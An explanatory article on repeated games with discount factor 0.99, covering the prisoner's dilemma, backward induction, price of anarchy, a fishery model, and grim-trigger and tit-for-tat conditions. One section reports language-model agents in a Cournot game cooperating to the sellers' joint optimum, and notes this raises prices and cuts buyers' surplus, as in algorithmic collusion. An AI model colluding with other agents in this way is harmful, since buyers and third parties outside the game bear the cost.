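# Discounted repeated games with a discount factor of 0.99 as a model of long-run cooperation between AI agents

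## Discounted repeated games and the meaning of 0.99

A repeated game is a model from game theory in which the same players face the same decision round after round and can react to earlier rounds. Economists and political scientists use it to study how parties that care only about their own payoffs might come to cooperate. The parties could be two firms that can undercut each other's prices, or two rival states that can each spend more on arms. Researchers who build AI agents use it for the same purpose when the agents have separate owners and goals. Most versions include a discount factor, written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.99, each round counts 1% less than the one before.

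### The prisoner's dilemma

The single-round game that the players repeat is the stage game, and the usual choice is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, with no way to bind themselves to a promise, whether to cooperate or defect. Four letters name what a player can earn: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 come from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, and the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, part of the manual for a software library that reruns them, gives the full matrix (Row's payoff first):

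| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row earns more by defecting either way, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Row can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs.

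A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) finds the equilibrium by checking each outcome. Either player gains 2 by switching from mutual cooperation. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. Either player loses 1 by switching from mutual defection. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

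Repetition changes what a strategy is. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, defines a history as the sequence of actions that both players have taken so far, and a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. There are four possible outcomes per round, so ten rounds already allow more than a million histories, and a strategy has to cover them all, including those that never come about. "Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever" does it in one line. (Its name is grim trigger.)

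A Nash equilibrium requires strategies to be best responses only along the path that play actually takes, so it can include some odd strategies. Suppose Column always defects, and Row defects unless Row has already cooperated twice, in which case Row cooperates from then on. Row never cooperates, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. But after a history in which Row had cooperated twice, Row would get 0 every round when it could get 1 by defecting. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test to exclude such cases. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, so a player would be willing to carry out any threat in their strategy if the moment came.

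### Adding up the rounds

Comparing strategies over an endless game takes some way to total the payoffs. Plain addition fails, because 3 + 3 + 3 + … and 1 + 1 + 1 + … are both infinite. With discounting, a player who earns u₀ in the first round, u₁ in the second and so on has the total

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

which is finite whenever δ is below 1. For a constant payoff c the total is c/(1 − δ). To see this, call the sum of the weights z = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Multiplying by δ removes the leading 1 and changes nothing else, so δz = z − 1, which gives z = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99 the weights sum to 100. Cooperation forever is worth 300 to each player, and defection forever is worth 100.

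Those totals are hard to compare with the payoff matrix, so theorists usually multiply the sum by (1 − δ). The normalised payoff is then 3 for permanent cooperation and 1 for permanent defection, in the same units as a single round. It is a weighted average of the round payoffs, with 1% of the weight on the first round, 0.99% on the second, about 0.98% on the third, and so on. A player can gain at most 2 extra points by defecting against a cooperator in the first round, which raises the normalised payoff by 0.02.

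One alternative to discounting is to score an endless game by its long-run average payoff per round. A thousand rounds of defection at the start would then not change the score, because the effect of any finite number of rounds on the average shrinks to zero. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) gives the usual reasons for preferring discounting, which are that it is technically convenient and that it reflects how little the distant future matters to present decisions. The paper also notes that predictions then depend on all players knowing the exact discount factor and knowing that the others know it, which is a lot to assume.

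### Taste, chance and training setting

A discount factor of 0.99 can mean different things. In the oldest economic reading, it describes a player's preference for a point now over a point next round. It can also be a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, it is a setting that an engineer chooses.

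The discount factor δ can represent either how much players value later payoffs or the probability that the game continues after each round. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents these as equivalent interpretations. To see why, suppose every payoff keeps its full value, but the game stops after each round with probability 1 − δ. The players reach the second round with probability δ and the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected total is then u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …, which is the discounted sum, so any strategy that is best under one interpretation is best under the other. This remains true throughout the game, since with δ = 0.99 a player in round 40 faces the same 99% chance of another round as a player in round 1.

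The argument holds only if the chance of ending is constant and unaffected by anyone's actions, and if players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected total. A random ending makes the total uncertain, and some players would accept a lower expected total to avoid that. *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games* examines a way around the second condition, paying people only for the last round they play. The chance that the first round is the last is 1 − δ, for the second it is (1 − δ)δ, and for the third (1 − δ)δ². These are the weights in the normalised payoff, and they stay the same whatever the player's attitude to risk. Paying for one randomly chosen round makes players put more weight on the present. In the laboratory, though, people seemed to look ahead most when they were paid for every round.

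If an experimenter both shrinks payoffs by 1% a round and ends the game with probability 1% after each round, the second round has a weight of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The effective discount factor is then about 0.98, and the weights sum to about 50 instead of 100. The players still play 100 rounds on average, but they have the same incentives as in a game that lasts about 50 rounds on average and has payoffs that don't shrink.

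People can behave differently in two repeated games that offer the same incentives. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) had New York University students play a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75 under several arrangements. One group of 50 played with random ending alone. Another group of 48 played four certain rounds with shrinking payoffs, after which the payoffs stopped shrinking and random ending took over, so no round was discounted twice. The two games are equivalent for a risk-neutral player, and cooperation could be an equilibrium in both. Yet students cooperated in 75% of first rounds in the first group and 53% in the second, a statistically significant gap, even though the second group's matches were designed to last longer (seven rounds on average, against four). Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that more students in the second group always defected.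 The theory permits both outcomes at δ = 0.75, but the gap shows that δ alone does not fully describe an experiment.

The discount factor used in training is only loosely related to the one in game theory. Machine-learning papers write it as γ (gamma) where game theory uses δ, and Garrido-Merchán calls this clash the most frequent source of confusion for people who read both literatures. A game theorist reads the number as the player's patience, while a reinforcement-learning researcher reads it as part of the definition of the return, the quantity that the algorithm is designed to maximise. An engineer can set γ to 0.99 and still choose whether the agents meet for ten rounds or ten thousand.

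### What 0.99 amounts to

If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which equals the sum of the discount weights. The half-life is the number of rounds after which a payoff has lost half its weight.

| δ | Expected rounds | Half-life in rounds | Weight on first round | Weight on first 10 rounds | Weight on first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
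| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the horizon by five. Rounds after the hundredth then carry more than a third of the total weight, compared with almost none at 0.95.

A typical match is shorter than the expected length of 100 rounds. Half of all matches are over by round 69, and the most likely length is one round, at 1%. A minority of very long matches raises the average, with about 37% of matches running past round 100 and 5% past round 300. Laboratory games are usually far shorter. At the 0.75 that Fréchette and Yuksel used, only 13% of matches last more than seven rounds, compared with 93% at 0.99.

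The discount factor applies per round, and a round can be any length. If the players meet once a year, 0.99 means that they discount the future by 1% a year, and a payoff 69 years away has about half the weight of one today. If they meet daily, a payoff one year away has less than 3% of the weight, and a person who discounted the future that steeply would seem extremely impatient. If two programs exchange an offer every second, a payoff loses half its weight when it is 69 seconds away.

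It is often more sensible to start from how much real time passes between rounds. A player who discounts by 5% a year and plays once a day has a δ of about 0.99986 per round. Shorter rounds push δ towards 1 even if the player is no more patient, because less time passes before the other side can respond. Similarly, a relationship with a given risk of breaking up each month has a higher continuation probability per round if its rounds are shorter. A reader told only that δ = 0.99 therefore knows how much the next round matters, but not whether the player is patient.

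### Why a known hundredth round is different

A game expected to last 100 rounds has very different equilibria from a game that both players know will last exactly 100. In the fixed game, nothing follows round 100, so it is an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma and both players defect, whatever has happened before. Both players know this in round 99, so cooperating then can earn no later reward and defecting can draw no extra punishment, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. Each player ends with 100 points, undiscounted, when steady cooperation would have given each of them 300.

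This backward induction argument shows that constant defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the finite game. Slantchev proves the stronger result that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game leads to defection in every round that is actually played.

With a 0.99 chance of continuing after each round, the game has no fixed last round from which backward induction can start. Players who reach round 100 can expect 99 further rounds on average, just as they could in round 1, and their current choices can still affect those rounds. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that an indefinite game also has inefficient equilibria when players discount the future heavily.

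According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025), backward induction applies whenever the players share knowledge of any upper bound on the game's length, however remote. For example, a program might continue with probability 0.99 after each round but always stop at round 1,000. The chance of reaching that round is only about 1 in 23,000, but in theory both players would defect in it, hence also in round 999, and so on back to the first round.

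People mostly don't play this way. In the first known experiment with the game, in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play exactly 100 rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. In written comments on a draft of the report, John Nash attributed this to the inability of human players to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also distinguished the game of fixed length from one of indefinite length, and observed that a constant chance of ending and a constant rate of "interest" on payoffs are equivalent.

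Later theorists found that small departures from the assumptions can restore cooperation. Against a partner who plays grim trigger for all 100 rounds, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, which adds 2 points to a total of 300. A player who ignores differences that small has no reason to deviate. A slight suspicion that the other player is not fully rational can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1982 work by David Kreps and colleagues in which rational players who suspect each other of simply copying the other's last move can cooperate until near the end. Experimenters still tend to remove the known ending. Axelrod's first tournament used matches of fixed length, and the main change in the second was to vary the length, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025).

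## How far the Nash equilibrium falls short of the social optimum

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who always defect earn 100 points each at δ = 0.99, and two who always cooperate earn 300 each. Mutual cooperation is also the social optimum, the outcome with the highest combined payoff. The pair earns 6 points per round when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. By always defecting, they lose 400 of a possible 600 points. The total loss grows with δ, although the loss per round stays the same. At δ = 0.5, where the discount weights sum to 2 instead of 100, each player loses 4 points instead of 200.

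### The worst equilibrium and the best

The stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, but the repeated game can have others, so the size of the gap depends on which equilibrium we compare with the social optimum.

If Column always defects, nothing Row does will change Column's later actions, so Row can only maximise its payoff in each round separately, which means defecting. The same holds for Column if Row always defects. This argument doesn't depend on δ, so permanent defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, including 0.99. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that the only equilibria available to learning agents whose policies ignore the history are repetitions of a stage-game equilibrium.

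No equilibrium is worse for either player than mutual defection in every round. A player who always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever the partner does, for a discounted total of at least 100. If a pair of strategies gave a player less than that, the player would switch to always defecting. One point per round is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold someone who responds as well as possible.

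Computer scientists measure this shortfall with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the optimal total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. A value of 1 means no loss. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes the price of stability as the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator can pick the equilibrium. When the players meet only once, both ratios are 3. Repetition leaves the price of anarchy at 3 because the bad equilibrium remains, but it lowers the price of stability to 1 if the players are patient enough for the threat of punishment to deter defection, as they are at a discount factor of 0.99.

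The difference between the two ratios measures how much the designer of a system of agents could gain by selecting a better equilibrium. That gain can be zero, as in a standard traffic example that Garrido-Merchán uses. Drivers choose between a road where the travel time is always 1 and a road where it equals the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road and has a travel time of 1, while a planner would split the traffic in half for an average of 0.75. Both ratios are 4/3, so the designer can improve the outcome only by changing the payoffs, for instance with a toll.

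Some authors define the price of anarchy for a whole class of games rather than for one game. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* defines it as the worst ratio over all instances of the auction it studies and proves an upper bound of e/(e − 1), about 1.58. The class of prisoner's dilemmas has no such bound, because with R fixed at 3 the ratio grows without limit as P shrinks towards 0.

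### What the ratio depends on

Adding 10 to every payoff changes T, R, P and S to 15, 13, 11 and 10 but leaves the incentives and equilibria unchanged. Mutual defection still gives each player 2 points a round less than mutual cooperation, but the price of anarchy drops from 3 to 13/11, about 1.18. Subtracting 1 from the original payoffs instead reduces the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and makes the ratio infinite.

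*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for road traffic. A stretch of road that every driver must use before reaching the junction adds the same cost to every route. This changes no driver's choice but moves the ratio towards 1. The paper instead measures each agent's payoff from a reference point, the level at which the agent would rather withdraw. If each player in the running example could withdraw and receive 0.5 a round, the ratio would be 2.5/0.5 = 5. The choice of reference point matters for trained agents because an engineer picks their reward numbers and may have had no particular zero in mind.

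A simple alternative is the share of the gap that the players close, which is their total payoff minus the stage-equilibrium total, divided by the optimal total minus the stage-equilibrium total. It is 0 for permanent defection and 1 for the optimum, and shifting or rescaling all the payoffs together doesn't change it. For example, two players who take turns defecting alone earn a total of 5 points a round, so they close (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 75% of the gap.

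Adding up payoffs assumes that a point for Row is worth as much as a point for Column. Shilov and colleagues show that if the agents' units are not comparable, the appropriate measure is the product of their gains over the reference point. A planner who cares only about the worst-off agent would use the lower of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation scores highest on all three measures in the running example, but with other payoffs it might not.

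### When taking turns beats mutual cooperation

If T, the payoff for defecting alone, rises from 5 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 7 > 3 > 1 > 0. But a round with one defector now yields 7 points in total, one more than mutual cooperation, so the pair does best when exactly one player defects in every round.

If the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, at δ = 0.99 the first to defect earns 7 + 7δ² + 7δ⁴ + … = 7/(1 − δ²), about 351.8. The other earns δ times that, about 348.2. Permanent cooperation would give each player 300. The price of anarchy is now 3.5, and the price of stability is still 1. A player whose turn it is to cooperate earns nothing that round, but continuing to alternate is worth about 348 points, compared with 100 if breaking the arrangement leads to permanent defection.

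The sum of payoffs does not depend on which player defects. If Row defected in every round while Column always cooperated, the total would again be 700, all of it Row's. This is a social optimum by the definition above, but it is not an equilibrium, since Column can secure 100 by defecting. The product and the minimum of the two payoffs are both far lower than under alternation.

Alternating is harder to start than cooperating. Both players want to defect first, which is worth about 3.5 points, but if both try, they get 1 each. Neill, in *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, stresses that players in such games have to coordinate precisely, and in a noisy environment. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry in infinitely repeated 2 × 2 games*, analyse a strategy that combines turn taking with independent randomisation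 by each player. The loss from randomising can be small. If both players flipped fair coins until one cooperated while the other defected, and alternated from there, they would waste one round on average and lose about 3 of their 700 points.

Stark (2010) complains that research on cooperation mostly leaves out games in which S + T exceeds 2R. The running example is not such a game, since S + T is 5 and 2R is 6. The omission matters when reading experiments that report only how often agents cooperate, because more cooperation can mean a lower total payoff. If T were 7, a pair that takes turns defecting would cooperate half the time and earn the highest possible total, while a pair that always cooperates would earn less.

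### A shared fishery where the gap survives at 0.99

In all these examples, a good equilibrium exists at δ = 0.99 because players can react to what the other did. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) studies a case where they can't. Two countries fish the same stock, and each country's catch depends on how many fish there are, not on anyone's past behaviour. This is not strictly a repeated game, since the stock changes from season to season, but the discounting is the same.

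*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) sets out the model in full. If the stock is x and the two countries catch c₁ and c₂, next season's stock is (x − c₁ − c₂)^α, where the growth exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Stock is measured in units in which an unfished stock settles at 1. With α = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5. Each country's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, so a 10% larger catch adds the same amount to the payoff whether the catch is small or large.

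At the joint optimum, the countries leave a share δα of the stock in the water. At δ = 0.99 and α = 0.5 that is 49.5%, and each country takes about 25%. In equilibrium each country catches

λ = (1 − δα)/(2 − δα)

of the stock, about 33.6%, and they leave δα/(2 − δα), or 32.9%.

The difference comes from the factor 1 − λ. A country that leaves an extra fish in the sea has more fish to catch next season, but the rival will take a share λ of whatever is added, so only 1 − λ of the benefit of waiting is left. The countries therefore leave a share δα(1 − λ) = 0.495 × 0.664 = 0.329 of the fish, instead of δα = 0.495. Solving 1 − 2λ = δα(1 − λ) for λ gives the formula above.

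| δ (with α = 0.5) | Stock left at the joint optimum | Stock left in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 29.0% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 32.9% |
| approaching 1 | 50% | 33.3% |

More patience reduces the share of the stock that the countries catch, but it also reduces the optimal share, and even perfectly patient countries would leave only a third of the stock. Starting from the same stock, each country catches a third more in the first season than it would at the optimum. But once the stock has settled, each catches only about 11.0% of the unfished level per season, compared with 12.5% under joint management.

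Amir and Nannerup's formulas for the total payoffs imply that, starting from equal stocks, moving from the equilibrium to the optimum is worth as much to each country as a permanent 12% increase in its catch. This comparison is more natural than the price of anarchy, which is no use here because the catches are fractions and their logarithms are negative.

With more countries, the equilibrium falls much further short of the optimum. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives each country's equilibrium share as (1 − δα)/(δα + N(1 − δα)) for N countries, which reduces to λ for two. Ten countries would together leave only 8.9% of the stock, although the optimum is still to leave 49.5%.

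If the remaining stock instead multiplies by a constant r each season, the gap can determine whether the fish survive. *Fishing is not an easy game* (Da Costa, 2025) restates Levhari and Mirman's result that joint management lets the stock grow while competition wipes it out whenever r lies between 1/δ and 2/δ − 1. At δ = 0.99, that range is growth of about 1.0% to 2.0% a season. With 1.5% growth, the stock net of the catch would rise by about 0.5% a season under joint management and shrink by about 0.5% under competition. Patience helps in this version, since the range is wider at δ = 0.9, running from about 11% to 22%.

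Da Costa points out that Levhari and Mirman rule out threats by assumption, which is questionable when the same countries meet every year. Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987) lets the countries respond to past catches. Each keeps to an agreed catch until the other overfishes, after which both return to the Levhari–Mirman catches for good. Cave concludes that such threats can leave both countries better off, though repeated or severe defections limit how much they can cooperate. By the condition that Amir and Nannerup derive from Cave's work, δ = 0.99 and α = 0.5 are enough to support the full optimum. However, the Levhari–Mirman equilibrium remains an equilibrium even when strategies can depend on history, just as permanent defection does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

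So the restriction on strategies, not impatience, kept the countries from reaching the optimum. Many AI agents face a similar restriction. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the prisoner's dilemma a network without memory can sustain only the stage-game equilibrium, but one bit of memory can be enough for cooperation.

Less information can also help. Amir and Nannerup show that if each country commits at the start to a complete schedule of catches, without observing the stock afterwards, the Nash equilibrium coincides with the joint optimum. A rival with a fixed schedule can't take a share of the fish that a country leaves behind, so the factor 1 − λ drops out. They suggest that a regulator could ask fishing fleets for binding plans. The result requires growth without random shocks and countries that don't compete in the same market. It also requires someone to enforce the plans, and two self-interested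 players in a repeated game have no such enforcer.

### Language-model agents in two market games

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) measures where the play of language-model agents falls between the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. A language-model agent is a large language model that receives the rules and history of a game and chooses an action. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own session, and could not communicate with each other.

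One game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total quantity determines the price. With two agents, each earned 15x − xX, where x is its own quantity and X is the total. In the stage-game equilibrium, each agent produces 5 and earns 25. Their combined payoff is highest when each produces 3.75 and earns 28.1. The price of anarchy is only 1.125, so the dilemma is mild compared with the running example.

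Both agents started at a quantity of 5, the Nash equilibrium. In round 2 one agent cut its quantity to 4, which reduced its own payoff from 25 to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other agent then also cut to 4, and by round 5 both were at 3.75, the social optimum. When Yao and colleagues made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625 in round 6, the other went back up to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the first agent had cut its quantity to 2.5.

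Yao and colleagues summarise such choices with θ, the weight an agent seems to put on the other's payoff. A selfish agent has θ = 0, and an agent that counts both payoffs equally has θ = 1. Choosing a quantity of 4 against 5 corresponds to θ = 0.4, and the agents reached θ = 1 by round 5. The weight fell towards the end. In round 9 one agent raised its quantity to 4.5, which corresponds to θ = 0.6. The last round included a quantity of 5.25, which is the most profitable reply to 4.5 and so corresponds to θ = 0. Backward induction predicts that both agents would choose 5 in every round, so their behaviour was closer to that of people in games of known length than to the theoretical prediction.

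In the other game, two agents bid for a resource worth 2 in total, which a network operator split in proportion to their bids. At the stage equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both lower their bids equally, the split stays the same and each pays less, so the pair does best by bidding close to zero, which would earn each agent almost 1. In one run, the agents had lowered their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 before round 3, closing 70% of the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum. Over successive ten-round runs, they settled near the optimum.

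This result depended largely on the prompt, which told the agents that lowering all bids together would benefit everyone, advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid, and told them to punish a partner who exploited it. Agents instructed to maximise only the current round went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents that had the long-run goal but no such advice changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their random first moves. In games with more agents, cooperation also failed when each agent saw only the total of all actions, even though that total was enough for an agent to work out its own payoff. It also failed when the agents valued the good very differently. The study shows that these agents can find the joint optimum with coaching, but its games had ten undiscounted rounds and a known end, so it can't show what they would do at δ = 0.99.

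### Whose welfare counts

The "optimum" in both games counts only the agents' own payoffs. In the bidding game, the agents pay their bids to the network operator. They get 2 from the resource however low they bid, so lower bids only transfer money from the operator to the agents. If the operator's revenue counts as welfare, the stage equilibrium is already optimal.

In the Cournot game, cooperation between the agents is harmful by the wider measure. The payoffs are those of two sellers with no costs who face a price of 15 − X. Buyers' surplus in the table below is the most that buyers would pay for the goods minus what they do pay.

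| | Stage equilibrium | Sellers' joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity per seller | 5 | 3.75 |
| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Sellers' combined profit | 50 | 56.3 |
| Buyers' surplus | 50 | 28.1 |
| Everyone's total | 100 | 84.4 |

The sellers gain about 6 points by cooperating and the buyers lose about 22. The highest possible total for sellers and buyers together is 112.5, at a price of zero, and the selfish equilibrium comes closer to it than the cooperative outcome does. Apt and Schäfer describe it as a well-known feature of Cournot competition that competition between producers drives the price at the Nash equilibrium below the price at their "social optimum".

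In Levhari and Mirman's fishery model, the countries eat what they catch, so no outside buyer pays more when they fish less. In a market, competition authorities call the move from the stage equilibrium to the players' joint optimum collusion, and they worry that pricing algorithms might learn to collude without being told to.

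## How future punishment makes cooperation an equilibrium

The players' joint optimum is hard to sustain because at least one player usually gains by departing from it. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points in that round. Without a contract to prevent this, deterring it requires that the defector lose more than 2 points in later rounds. The simplest way to arrange this is grim trigger, under which any defection ends cooperation for good. Axelrod called it "Friedman", after the economist James Friedman, who used the idea in a 1971 paper.

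### The grim-trigger condition

The one-shot deviation principle lets us check that grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium without examining every combination of rounds in which a player could depart from it. With discounting, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if no player can gain, after any history, by changing their action in one round and then returning to their strategy.

To see why, suppose that some longer deviation raised the player's payoff. Rounds in the far future carry almost no weight, so the deviation would still be profitable if the player stopped deviating after some large number of rounds. If deviating only in the last of these rounds is not profitable, the player can drop that step without loss and test the round before it in the same way. The deviation as a whole is profitable, so at least one of its rounds must be profitable by itself. Garrido-Merchán equates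 subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality, which lets a reinforcement-learning program check a long plan one step at a time.

Under grim trigger there are only two kinds of history to check. If someone has already defected, the partner will defect in every future round regardless. Cooperating once would earn 0 instead of 1 and change nothing later, so neither player wants to abandon the punishment alone. If nobody has defected, continued cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). A defector gets T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

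R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, the critical discount factor for grim trigger is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Garrido-Merchán calculates that cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67 at δ = 0.4, while at δ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

Grim trigger has a player defect after any player's defection, including their own. Some descriptions have a player defect only after the opponent does. Under that version, a player who had just defected alone would have to cooperate in the next round against a partner who is certain to defect. That version is still a Nash equilibrium at δ = 0.5 and above, but it isn't subgame perfect.

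No other strategy can sustain permanent mutual cooperation when δ is below 0.5, because a defector can always get at least 1 per round afterwards. But players can take turns defecting at a lower δ. The player whose turn it is to cooperate earns 0 now and 5 in the next round, whereas defecting would earn 1 in every round. Taking turns is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is at least 0.25. Two agents with δ = 0.4 could therefore earn a combined 5 points per round, although they could not sustain mutual cooperation.

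At δ = 0.99 the threshold is far away. The weights on all future rounds sum to δ/(1 − δ) = 99, so a defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 × 99 = 198. Written in this form, the general condition is

T − R ≤ 99 × (R − P),

which means that 0.99 deters any temptation up to 99 times the per-round value of cooperation. With the other payoffs unchanged, T could rise to 201 before defection paid, although long before that the players would do better by taking turns.

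Cooperation can also be an equilibrium when punishment is delayed. If the partner finds out about each defection d rounds afterwards, a defector collects T for d rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵈ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With δ = 0.99, this holds for delays of up to 68 rounds.

Garrido-Merchán warns that an experimenter who finds defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 0.5, not a property of the learning algorithm. The threshold explains the difference between the two settings, but it doesn't fully explain the cooperation at 0.6. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium there, so something about the algorithm must have led the agents to cooperate.

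### Shorter punishments

Grim trigger permanently ends cooperation after one defection, which is much more punishment than deterrence requires when δ = 0.99. If both players instead defect for k rounds after a defection and then return to cooperating, the defector still gains T − R but loses R − P in each of the k rounds, for a total discounted loss of (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

In the running example, one round of punishment is slightly too short to deter defection, because the defector gains 2 and loses only 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. Two rounds are enough, because the loss rises to 2 × (0.99 + 0.9801) = 3.94. Neither player gains by cooperating alone during the punishment, since that earns 0 instead of 1. Punishing a defection with two rounds of mutual defection is therefore also a subgame perfect equilibrium.

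| Rounds of mutual defection | Smallest δ that deters defection | Highest T deterred at δ = 0.99 | Cost to each player once punishment starts, at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 | 4.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 6.94 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 8.88 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 21.9 | 19.1 |
| Forever | 0.5 | 201 | 200 |

A single round of punishment narrowly fails to deter defection, though it would work if T were 4.98. Ten rounds work for players who are barely more patient than endless punishment requires, and reduce each player's payoff by about a tenth as much. This loss matters a great deal if players sometimes misread each other or make mistakes. Without such errors, it doesn't matter in equilibrium, because nobody defects and the punishment never starts.

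### Tit for tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. It answers one defection with one defection, which is enough to deter defection at a discount factor of 0.99, although a single round of mutual defection is not. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation must cooperate while the partner defects, and gets S = 0 in that round instead of R = 3. The defector gains T − R = 2 and loses δ(R − S) = 2.97, so the critical discount factor is (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

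There might be a cleverer way to exploit the strategy. To rule this out, Garrido-Merchán treats play against tit for tat as a decision problem with two states, according to whether the partner is about to cooperate or defect. The partner's next action is always the player's last one, so a best plan only has to name one action for each state. From the start of the game, that leaves three patterns to compare:

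| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.89 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 251.3 |

From 2/3 upwards nothing beats always cooperating, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 2/3, cooperation is possible with grim trigger but not with tit for tat. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an engineer has to choose the discount factor and the agent's memory together, since the memory determines which punishments the agent can carry out. (In a game where (T − R)/(T − P) is the larger of the two fractions, that is the threshold for tit for tat as well, because always defecting is then the more tempting deviation.)

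Tit for tat fails the stricter test of subgame perfection. Suppose Row has just defected alone. Under tit for tat, Column defects next while Row copies Column's earlier cooperation, and they swap roles every round after that. At δ = 0.99 this is worth 251.3 to Column. If Column cooperated instead, both players would immediately return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 300 to Column. Column therefore prefers not to punish the defection. This is true at every δ above 2/3, the same range in which the threat of punishment would deter Row if it were credible.

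The problem is worse after both players have defected. Two tit-for-tat players would then defect forever and earn 100 points each, though either could earn 248.7 by cooperating once and starting the cycle of alternation. Tit for tat is subgame perfect only if δ equals both (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). These are 0.67 and 0.25 in the running example, so tit for tat is not subgame perfect at any discount factor. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both equal 0.5, so it is subgame perfect only at δ = 0.5.

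### Groups that share a public good

The same reasoning extends to more than two players. In a public goods game, each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or puts it in a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r, where 1 < r < n, and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back only r/n, so in the stage game's equilibrium everyone keeps their unit and earns 1. If all contribute, each earns r.

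Under grim trigger, everyone contributes until someone fails to, and then nobody contributes again. A player who withholds while the others contribute earns 1 + r(n − 1)/n. Putting this in place of T, with R = r and P = 1, gives a one-round gain of 1 − r/n and a critical discount factor of

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

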